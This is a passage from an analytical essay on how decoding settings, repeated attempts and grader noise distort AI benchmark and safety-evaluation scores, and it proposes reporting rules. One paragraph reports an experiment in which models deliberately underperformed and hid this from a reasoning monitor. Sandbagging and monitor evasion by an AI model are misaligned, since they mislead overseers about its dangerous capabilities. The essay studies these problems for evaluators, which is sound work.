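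The term pass@1 is less informative when a product makes several attempts internally. xAI sells a version of Grok 4 called Heavy, in which several AI agents work on the same problem. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives xAI's own scores on that exam (HLE). Grok 4 scored 25.4% by itself, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in the Heavy version. The 44.4% score describes Heavy fairly, because customers who buy it get the extra agents. It would be misleading to use that score to describe the ordinary Grok 4, or to compare Heavy with a single-agent rival without accounting for the difference in cost.

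Some benchmarks combine several attempts under their official rules. The *GLM-5.3* card reports a Terminal-Bench 3.0 score averaged over three attempts per task. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, each task's score combines everything the model achieved across three "revisions", which is closer to pass@3. Z.ai did not choose this rule after seeing the results, but readers comparing the two rows need to know that they measure different things.

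Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card gives scores but refers readers to another page for the methodology. Anthropic's release notes explain which settings customers can change, but not which ones Anthropic used in its benchmarks. Readers therefore often have to consult several documents to find out how a company obtained a score, and some details may not be in any of them.

### Which questionable practices the record documents

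*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways reported results can mislead, several of which match the cases above. "Runtime" here means the settings used while the model is answering.

| Practice | Meaning | Example given by Leech and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime hacking | Picking the best decoding settings after seeing the results | Gemini's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
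| Runtime nerfing | Giving rivals worse settings or fewer attempts | Gemini with 32 votes against GPT-4 Turbo without voting |
| Harness hacking | Picking the best evaluation software after seeing the results | Llama-65B scoring about 30% lower with one program |
| Point scores | Reporting a single run without error bars | Runs on GPQA differing by up to 10% |
| Runtime hiding | Not disclosing the settings | No named case |

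The Grok 3 chart is a clear case of runtime nerfing, here meaning that a rival was given fewer attempts. It follows almost exactly the same pattern as the earlier Gemini comparison. Leech and colleagues say runtime nerfing can be accidental, so the term applies even without proof that anyone meant to mislead.

GLM-5's CyberGym result is a point score, which is fairly harmless because the benchmark has many tasks. The missing settings for MiniMath and GLM-5.1 fit the description of runtime hiding, unless the developers published them elsewhere.

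Harness hacking is harder to establish. The Llama-65B example shows that the choice of software can change a score greatly, but it does not show that anyone chose the software for its effect on the score. The "best" rows in the GLM tables do contain scores selected because they were the highest. However, Z.ai labels these rows and also reports the Terminus 2 scores, so this is closer to disclosed selection than to a hidden practice.

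Runtime hacking is the practice closest to selection bias, and the evidence for it is weak. Leech and colleagues cite Gemini's MMLU result, for which Google used a special rule combining voting with greedy decoding. They present it as an example of how a developer can exploit the freedom to vary methods between models while appearing fair. They don't list any rules that Google tried and rejected, and without that list we can't measure how much the choice inflated the score. They also say their examples show that questionable practices exist, not how common they are or how much they change results.

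Leech and colleagues consider it "essentially never acceptable" to optimise any aspect of an evaluation procedure, but Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model. Much of this disagreement depends on whether temperature is part of the model or part of the test. If customers can set the temperature, finding a good one is part of using the model well. Leech and colleagues agree that researchers should tune their own method and its rivals by a similar amount.

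Research papers contain the clearest examples of settings chosen based on their results, such as the temperatures for CodeGen and for the two models that Chen and colleagues compared with Codex. Some company reports give more than one score for the same model and benchmark, but the pairs in the GLM cards mix changes in software with changes in decoding settings, and the Grok 3 pairs compare single answers with votes across several answers. Estimating selection bias in a release report requires the scores from the developer's other trials, or at least the number of settings it tried.

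## Safety evaluations, where a low score can also mislead

Developers want high scores in their release tables, so choosing decoding settings after the fact tends to push those scores up. In safety evaluations, developers often want low scores, because they would like the model they are releasing to do badly at hacking and to comply with few harmful requests. Both scores can come out too low, but for different reasons.

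### Capability tests and behaviour tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example by choosing better decoding settings or allowing more attempts. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If a model solves 20% of hacking tasks at the default temperature and 45% at a better one, an evaluator who tests only the default will report less than half the success rate an attacker could get. Searching for the best setting is therefore part of the evaluation. The result shows what someone can achieve with a certain amount of effort, so evaluators need to report their budget for settings, attempts per task and computation.

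OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a "lower bound" because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different agent software could raise them. A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told its models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. A temperature sweep would not reveal deliberate underperformance.

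A behaviour test measures how often a model does something harmful, such as answering a dangerous request. The setting with the fewest failures makes the model look safest, so selecting it after the fact biases the reported rate downward. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful reply to each of 200 prompts, whatever the temperature. If an evaluator runs the test once at each of ten temperatures and publishes the lowest rate, she will report 2.8% on average.

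Some settings may really produce fewer harmful replies. If a developer fixes such a setting for all users and measures the rate of harmful replies again after choosing it, the lower rate describes the product fairly. If users can change the temperature, that rate applies only to those who keep the default.

### A harmful reply with a chance of 1 in 1,000

Rare failures are hard to measure even without selection. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples will all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, as in the pass@k formula. The table uses $p = 1/1{,}000$. The last column gives the highest true rate compatible with seeing no harmful replies in $n$ samples, at 95% confidence.

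| Samples | Chance of seeing no harmful reply | Upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

If a model gives a harmful reply to a request 0.1% of the time, a test with 100 samples will most likely miss the behaviour, and one with 10,000 will almost certainly find it. The 100-sample test is unbiased, but any single estimate from it will be wrong. About nine evaluators in ten would report a rate of 0%, and the tenth would report 1% or more, at least ten times the true rate. If a million users sent the same request, about 1,000 would get a harmful reply.

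Selection makes this worse. An evaluator who draws 100 samples at each of four temperatures is almost certain to get a clean result from at least one of them. If she publishes only that one, readers will see 0%. If she pools all 400 samples, she still has a 67% chance of a clean result, but the upper limit falls from 3.0% to 0.75%.

Developers can't test at the scale of deployment, so researchers have tried to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query in a small test was to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures among up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

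### What one greedy answer per prompt can establish

Many safety tests use one greedy answer per prompt. Suppose the whole reply depends on the first token, and the model gives a 95% probability to a token that starts a refusal and 5% to one that starts a harmful answer. Greedy decoding refuses every time, but sampling produces the harmful answer 5% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.3% of the time at 0.5. A greedy test can also overstate how often sampling produces harmful answers. If the harmful token had a probability of 55%, greedy decoding would choose it every time.

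A greedy run over many prompts measures the share of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful. That share is the right number for a product that always decodes greedily, apart from the small numerical variation described earlier. It gives very little information about how often a product that samples will fail on any given prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models. They drew one greedy answer per request and 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0, and an automatic grader marked each answer as harmful or not.

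| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models' scores in the greedy column are too close to rank, because 1.6% is five requests and 0.3% is one. The models' order can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B had.

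The right-hand column is pass@10,000 for harmful behaviour, so it measures how many requests carry some risk, not how often users would get a harmful answer. The experiment also changed the temperature and the number of samples together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Grading errors matter more with so many samples. If the grader wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear in the right-hand column. Olmo's result suggests that the grader did better than that, because even if every flagged Olmo answer were a mistake, an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 would produce the 17.9%. The same error rate on Llama's answers could not account for 74.0%, although graders may make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's.

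Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Ten thousand samples of one wording therefore give a precise rate for that wording but a poor estimate for others.

### How refusals vary with temperature and seed

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models refuse harmful prompts. He sent 876 of them to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and five random seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label.

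| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 answers have more chances to differ than five. Many of the flips are fairly harmless, such as a change from a refusal to a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Answers to copyright requests were the least consistent. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, which was true of none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

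Larsen also calculated how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among five answers, and found 98.7% agreement at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The high figure at temperature 0 shows only that greedy answers are repeatable. The majority label is also a poor standard for safety. If two of five answers comply with a dangerous request, the majority label is still "refusal", and an evaluator whose single answer matches it will miss the problem. To detect rare failures, she needs the share of harmful answers, which a majority vote discards.

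About 13% of model-prompt pairs produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 tries. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, while the paper's other figures imply an average of about 6% across all temperatures. An evaluator could therefore have roughly halved the reported rate by choosing the temperature with the lowest one. Larsen suggests that answers at temperature 1.0 may be less coherent and engage less with the request, in which case the lower rate would not mean the model was more cautious.

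He recommends low temperatures where safety is critical because they make a model's behaviour more consistent. But a consistent model can also give the same harmful answer every time. The experiment covers small models and direct requests, so the percentages may not apply to leading commercial models.

### When the grader has a temperature too

In most of these tests, another language model marks the answers, so that model's decoding settings also affect the score. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from the Japan AI Safety Institute. The institute's evaluation guide, summarised in Japan AISI (2026), starts with whether a system can control harmful output such as information about terrorism and crime.

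The aisev software called its grading model without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. When Tamba repeated the same run, items near the pass/fail boundary got different verdicts. Over 20 runs, the verdicts on a single item disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

Tamba then tried to remove the randomness. He made 690 calls to graders from two providers, across three model sizes and five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Even when he forced greedy decoding by allowing only the most likely token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. Evaluators who use Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 as the grader can't set the temperature.

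Seven borderline items can show that the problem exists, but not how often it affects a whole test. If a test has 100 items and the grader decides seven of them by coin toss, the standard deviation from grading alone is 1.3 points. If an evaluator grades the same answers five times and keeps the best total, the score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The effect is larger if a release depends on passing every item, because all seven would pass in only one run out of 128.

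Larsen's data show some grading noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the grader gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts. Llama 3.1 gave five identical answers to each of 643 prompts, and the grader gave mixed labels on one. The grader ran at the default temperature of 1.0.

Switching to a different grader can change the result more than running the same grader again. Two graders marked the same 35,005 answers from these two models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of them as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%. An evaluator who tried both and reported only the lower rate would have made harmful answers look about a third less common.

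Other experiments suggest that grading noise affects comparisons less. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. But the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at every temperature, correlating at about 0.88 with the intended ranking. This was an easier task than judging borderline items, because averaging five scores removes much of the noise and the answers came from three widely separated levels.

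Lowering the temperature also leaves errors unrelated to sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistently a small Qwen3 model judged pairs of answers. On hard cases, this measure stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety graders changed their verdicts even at temperature 0, and recommends averaging repeated runs. It also notes that a changed verdict may only mean that two answers are about equally safe. For borderline items, a single pass or fail hides useful information about how the verdicts split.

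### How system cards count attempts

Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards. The cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use different rules for combining attempts. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 without its additional safeguards. Both companies have since released newer models, covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

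ExploitBench shows the difference. It has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards a full attack on each. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra credit for every flag it reached in any of five attempts, and full marks if any attempt succeeded completely. By this rule Astra scored 100%. For its version of the score, Anthropic pools only three attempts, chosen at random from five. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 card also combines three attempts. A model with a 20% chance of a full attack on each attempt has a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 67% chance in five.

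Anthropic also reports results per attempt. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the software told it to keep trying after it stopped early. It completed a full attack in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. This per-attempt rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 100%, which pools the results of five attempts.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. OpenAI reports scores for one attempt (pass@1) and four attempts (pass@4). noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the launch, lists pass@1 as 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and pass@4 as 99.2% and 68.7%. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task, its pass@4 would be about 96%, so most of its failures must be on tasks it rarely or never solves. Extra attempts would therefore help an attacker using Sol less than its pass@1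 suggests.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking tasks and also gave two numbers. Astra solved nine of the tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine solved tasks are more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the average to one who would lose access after a failed attempt. Neither company needs consensus scoring for hacking tests, because testers can check directly whether an attack worked.

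OpenAI's tests of resistance to misuse combine attempts in the opposite way. In one test, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks, which is the every-time standard described earlier. Another test uses malicious instructions hidden in documents and websites, and the card reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attempts on average. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once 19% of the time.

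**Biology.** Refusals complicate these scores, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% before this adjustment and 90.00% after it. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving the refusals out, as the biosecurity group SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. On OpenAI's other three tests for this level of risk, the adjustment did not move the score across the threshold.

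On tests where refusals lowered the score, Anthropic instead used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 reports using a similar version in a test of covert influence campaigns. This method measures the ability directly, but the substitute has to be as capable as the released model. OpenAI tested both versions of Astra on predicting protein function and reported the higher score. The standard version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, both well below the threshold of 0.60. Choosing the higher of two scores adds a little upward bias, but overestimating a dangerous capability is more cautious than underestimating it.

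Averaging a model's attempts and taking the best one can lead to different conclusions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, and compared its average with the results of 57 people. On prediction, the average was above the 90th percentile but below the best person's score, which one of the eight attempts beat. If Anthropic's rule had used the best attempt, the model would have passed the higher of Anthropic's two benchmarks on prediction. But that comparison would have favoured the model, since no person's result came from eight tries.

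The version tested matters as much as the number of attempts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of one model with different safeguards. An early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA-order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version with the full production safeguards had also refused every request.

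Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how refusals can affect a benchmark score. On 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE-Bench, Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked the model and an older Claude model took over. The score was 22.90% when Vals AI counted the older model's results and 10.69% when it counted those tasks as failures. Both scores describe what customers can get from the released product, but neither is a good estimate of what the underlying model can do.

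**Autonomy.** OpenAI still relies on a set of benchmarks to assess AI research skills. One of them uses 41 real faults from its own experiments, and Astra scored 78.05% on it. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast its research was progressing. This approach avoids the choice between pass@1 and pass@k, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment with different settings.

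### Does the best of many settings overstate the risk?

Critics of heavy elicitation can object that the best score over many settings describes a situation real users rarely meet. They are partly right, because the best score also reflects luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a 40-task hacking test, whatever the setting, and a developer treats a score of 60% or more as dangerous. A single run reaches that score 13% of the time. The best of ten runs at different settings reaches it 76% of the time if their errors are independent. An attacker can't exploit that luck, and the evaluator can remove it by rerunning the best setting on new tasks.

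A gain from better decoding settings is real if it survives a repeat of the evaluation. The usual argument for counting it is that a determined user can search for it too. This is convincing for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked. Only one person needs to find a good configuration, since others can copy it. The argument is weaker for biology, because an attacker with ten plans for an experiment, only one of them sound, may be unable to tell which it is without months of laboratory work. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of its models is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. The average attempt is therefore a better guide to what a novice would get, while the best attempt is more relevant to an expert who can recognise it.

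The evaluator's search may also be smaller than the attacker's. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra used up to 64 helper agents to attack a well-protected browser. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure at any temperature.

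A company that hosts a model can watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, so a maximum score measured without safeguards overstates what most of its users could do. Once the weights are public or stolen, nobody can limit the number of attempts or the choice of settings. The same score can then be a fair estimate, or even an underestimate, of what attackers will achieve.

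## Rules for reporting decoding settings

A developer can follow most existing reporting standards without revealing how many decoding settings it tried, because the standards mainly cover the settings behind the published score. Most public results lack even those. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of these combinations, 93.9% had no reported temperature and 95.6% had no reported limit on answer length.

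One collection of evaluation results includes 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators' results included 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a run, and the developers' results included none. Some of the missing settings may exist elsewhere, because part of the collection comes from leaderboards, which can leave out a temperature that the developer published in a footnote.

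*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The 16% figure does not cover discarded decoding settings, and an ordinary confidence interval does not correct for them.

### What existing standards cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point. To get full credit, a developer must report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the sampling parameters, such as temperature.

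A developer that tried ten temperatures and published only the best score could still get full marks. One criterion calls for results under alternative conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking, but it is meant for major changes, such as different safeguards or tools. According to a footnote, changes in sampling usually don't count.

STREAM's example of good reporting shows why sampling needs separate treatment. An imaginary model averages 52.6% over five runs. It then scores 63.7% when it is given more computing resources and scored on the best of five answers to each question. Both changed at once, so readers can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the extra attempts.

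The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could do. They must also report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and how its scores compare across evaluation settings. That comparison could include rejected temperatures, but the Code does not require developers to list or count them. It also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is far too few to reveal a search over settings.

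In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, but does not mention discarded settings.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. The guidance tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also tells them to tune settings on items that do not count towards the reported score, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential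 mistakes" in elicitation. It does not specify which of these records evaluators must publish, and it does not cover tests of harmful behaviour or safeguards.

Shared file formats make it easier to publish settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format and a public repository for evaluation results. According to Reuel and colleagues, who used it as a source, the format has fields for temperature, top-p, answer length, prompt and reasoning. An evaluator could upload a record for every discarded run, but readers would not know whether any records were missing.

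*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register a plan before they start, then report and justify any departures from it. If the plan lists the decoding settings, readers can see which ones the evaluator dropped or added. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for an "audit trail" with every leaderboard score, but its proposal is mainly about the quality of the benchmark: how people reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests contain and whether the answers could have leaked into training data.

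| Source | Settings used | Settings tried and discarded |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Yes, for full credit | Not usually, for sampling |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Yes, as part of elicitation | No list or count |
| NIST (announcement of the draft) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| International Network | Yes | Yes, in the evaluator's records |
| Batzner and colleagues | Yes | Only if someone uploads the runs |
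| Carro and colleagues | Yes, if the plan lists them | Yes, as departures from the plan |
| Ganhotra | Not in his list | Not in his list |

### Proposed rules for capability scores

The following rules combine existing recommendations with new proposals. The last column shows which are which.

| Rule | Problem it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the settings in advance or tune them on other items. | Luck on the reported items inflates the score. | International Network |
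| 2. State how many settings you tried, and on which items. | Readers can't judge how much luck to expect. | Adapted from the International Network, which asks for records, and from Dodge and colleagues |
| 3. Give rival models the same tuning budget. | Extra tuning makes one model look better. | Leech and colleagues; Schaeffer and colleagues |
| 4. Report the number of runs and a confidence interval. | Readers mistake noise for a real difference. | McCaslin and colleagues |
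| 5. Print pass@1 at default settings beside any pass@k or consensus score. | Extra attempts make a model look better. | New proposal |

For the first rule, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the reported score. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, this would leave six to nine problems for the score. If the model solved half of them in a single run, the standard error would be 17 to 20 percentage points. An evaluator could instead tune on last year's competition and report on all 30 of this year's problems. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. Choosing among four temperatures usually takes far fewer items than developing a long prompt.

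The count in the second rule should include quick trials and earlier stages of tuning. Readers can see from a statement such as "12 settings, one run each, on the 300 reported questions" that the score is probably too high, and they can estimate by how much.

An equal budget gives each model the same number of settings and the same number of runs. The settings themselves can differ, because two models may work best in different ranges. But the evaluator should choose each range before seeing the results, or she could keep widening the range for her own model until it wins.

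The evaluator should also state whether a confidence interval covers accuracy on a fixed set of questions or accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A second report from NIST, AI 800-3, makes this distinction.

Under the fifth rule, "default" means the settings a customer gets without changing anything. The default score shows how well the model does without extra attempts or special tuning. xAI's Grok 3 chart would have met this rule for Grok 3 but broken the third rule, because the rival model did not get 64 attempts.

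### Proposed rules for safety tests

Safety tests need separate rules because a low score can make a model look safer than it is.

| Rule | Problem it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 6. For dangerous capabilities, report the best result and the search that produced it. | A weak search makes a dangerous model look safe. | Adapted from McCaslin and colleagues and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* |
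| 7. For harmful behaviour, report the rate at the deployed setting and the worst rate in a declared range. | An evaluator can pick the setting with the fewest failures. | New proposal |
| 8. State the grader's model, settings and number of verdicts per answer. | Grading noise or a change of grader alters the score. | McCaslin and colleagues, except for the temperature, which is a new proposal |

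Rule 6 allows evaluators to search on the reported items, because an attacker may do the same with a real target. The report should include the average result as well as the search budget, since the best result may be partly luck. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. If the best result is close to a threshold for action, the evaluator should repeat it on new tasks.

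The worst rate under rule 7 is also partly due to luck. In the earlier example of a 200-prompt test, where the true rate was 5% at every temperature, the highest of the ten measured rates would average about 7.5%. Repeating the test at the worst temperature with new prompts would give an unbiased estimate of the rate at that temperature.

The evaluator should declare the range of settings before the test and match it to what users can change. For a model with public weights, the range might be temperatures from 0 to 1.5. For a commercial model with a fixed temperature, it might be every level of reasoning effort.

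### A headline before and after

Suppose a developer announces a new open-weight model called Kestrel:

> Kestrel scores 79% on a 300-question science test, beating Heron's 70%.

The developer had tried 12 combinations of temperature and top-p on all 300 questions. For each combination, it drew 16 answers per question and took the most common one. It then published the best of the 12 scores. Heron's score came from a leaderboard that used one answer per question at default settings.

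Under the rules, the developer would instead set aside 100 questions for tuning and 200 for the reported score before running either model. Its announcement might then read:

> Kestrel and Heron performed about equally well on 200 science questions. With one answer per question at default settings, Kestrel scored 70.4% and Heron 69.1%. With a majority vote among 16 answers, they scored 75.5% and 74.0%. For each model, the developer tried the same 12 combinations of temperature and top-p on 100 other questions and kept the best. It registered this plan before the first run.

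A table would give the details, with 95% margins of error that cover the choice of questions:

| Measure | Kestrel | Heron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, default settings | 70.4% ± 5.1 | 69.1% ± 5.1 | 1.3 ± 3.9 |
| pass@1, tuned settings | 71.0% ± 5.1 | 69.8% ± 5.1 | 1.2 ± 3.9 |
| consensus@16, tuned settings | 75.5% ± 6.0 | 74.0% ± 6.1 | 1.5 ± 5.8 |

Kestrel's lead has shrunk from 9 points to 1.5. Voting helped Heron almost as much as it helped Kestrel, and tuning added less than a point to either model's pass@1. Kestrel's consensus score fell by 3.5 points. Some of that drop probably comes from removing selection bias, but the smaller set of questions may also have been a little harder.

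If the developer had already seen Kestrel's scores on all 300 questions, it would need new questions for the reported score. Splitting the original 300 afterwards would not be enough.

### Costs, secrecy and closed models

The rules don't always require more computation. In the Kestrel example, the original search tried 12 settings on 300 questions, with 16 answers per question at each setting, for a total of 57,600 answers. For each model, the new procedure uses 19,200 answers for tuning and 6,400 for the default and tuned scores, or 51,200 for both models. However, the developer now has to generate half of those answers with a rival's model, and an outside evaluator may have to pay for all of them.

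Cost already limits simpler tests. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores, but it used four runs per provider in its own comparison to save money. Agent tests can cost much more because each task may take hours. An evaluator with little money can use every model's default settings instead of tuning them. This avoids selection bias but may underestimate a model with poor defaults, so it is a bad way to save money on a dangerous-capability test.

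Developers may also object that their evaluation methods are commercial secrets. That is reasonable for prompts and agent software, but a rival would learn little from knowing that a company tried six temperatures between 0 and 1. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer disclose them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the public report that it has seen them. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must give the AI Office their full report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. These arrangements help regulators more than buyers, who must still rely on what the developer publishes.

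Closed models are harder to tune equally. If a company's own model lets users set the temperature and a competitor's doesn't, the company can't run the same sweep on both. It can compare them at their defaults, or limit the search to controls that both have, such as the number of attempts. The evaluator should record the provider and the date, because the International Network warns that commercial providers may change their configurations in ways that alter the results.

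### Proving that the plan came first

Registering a plan in advance makes it harder to hide discarded settings, but few evaluators seem to do it. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. But some plans may exist without a link, and evaluators may have had little reason to fill in a field in a new system.

Carro and colleagues point to medicine, where most countries require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis in advance. Registration is a weaker safeguard for benchmarks. A trial needs patients, doctors and months of work, so it is hard to run one secretly before registering it. A developer can run a benchmark on its own computers in an afternoon, pick the temperature that scores best and then register a plan to use it. Readers could not tell from the registration's genuine timestamp that the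 developer chose the temperature after seeing the results.

A developer could also register 12 plans, each with a different temperature, and mention only the one that did best. A public registry would prevent this if it showed every plan the developer filed for that model and benchmark.

Private test items offer stronger protection. If an outside evaluator keeps the questions secret until the developer has registered its settings, the developer can't have tuned those settings on them. The evaluator then runs the test and publishes the result, whatever it is. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions through a company's servers, so the developer may be able to see them during the first test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* bars signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. Evaluators still have to trust the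 developer to comply, or write new questions for each test.

Internal benchmarks are the hardest to check because nobody outside the company can rerun them or try other settings. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. He argues that internal benchmarks should come with the same audit trail as public ones.

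Complete logs can help when someone has the authority to inspect them. The International Network recommends keeping every input and output and labelling each run as debugging, tuning or final. An auditor could compare the number of answers in the logs with the provider's bills. This would work best for outside evaluators who pay for each request. A developer testing its own model on its own machines may have no bills, so the auditor would need its internal computing records.

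Legal enforcement covers only some inflated capability claims. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information. But the Code's evaluation rules concern serious risks, so they would not normally apply to a marketing claim about mathematics or coding.

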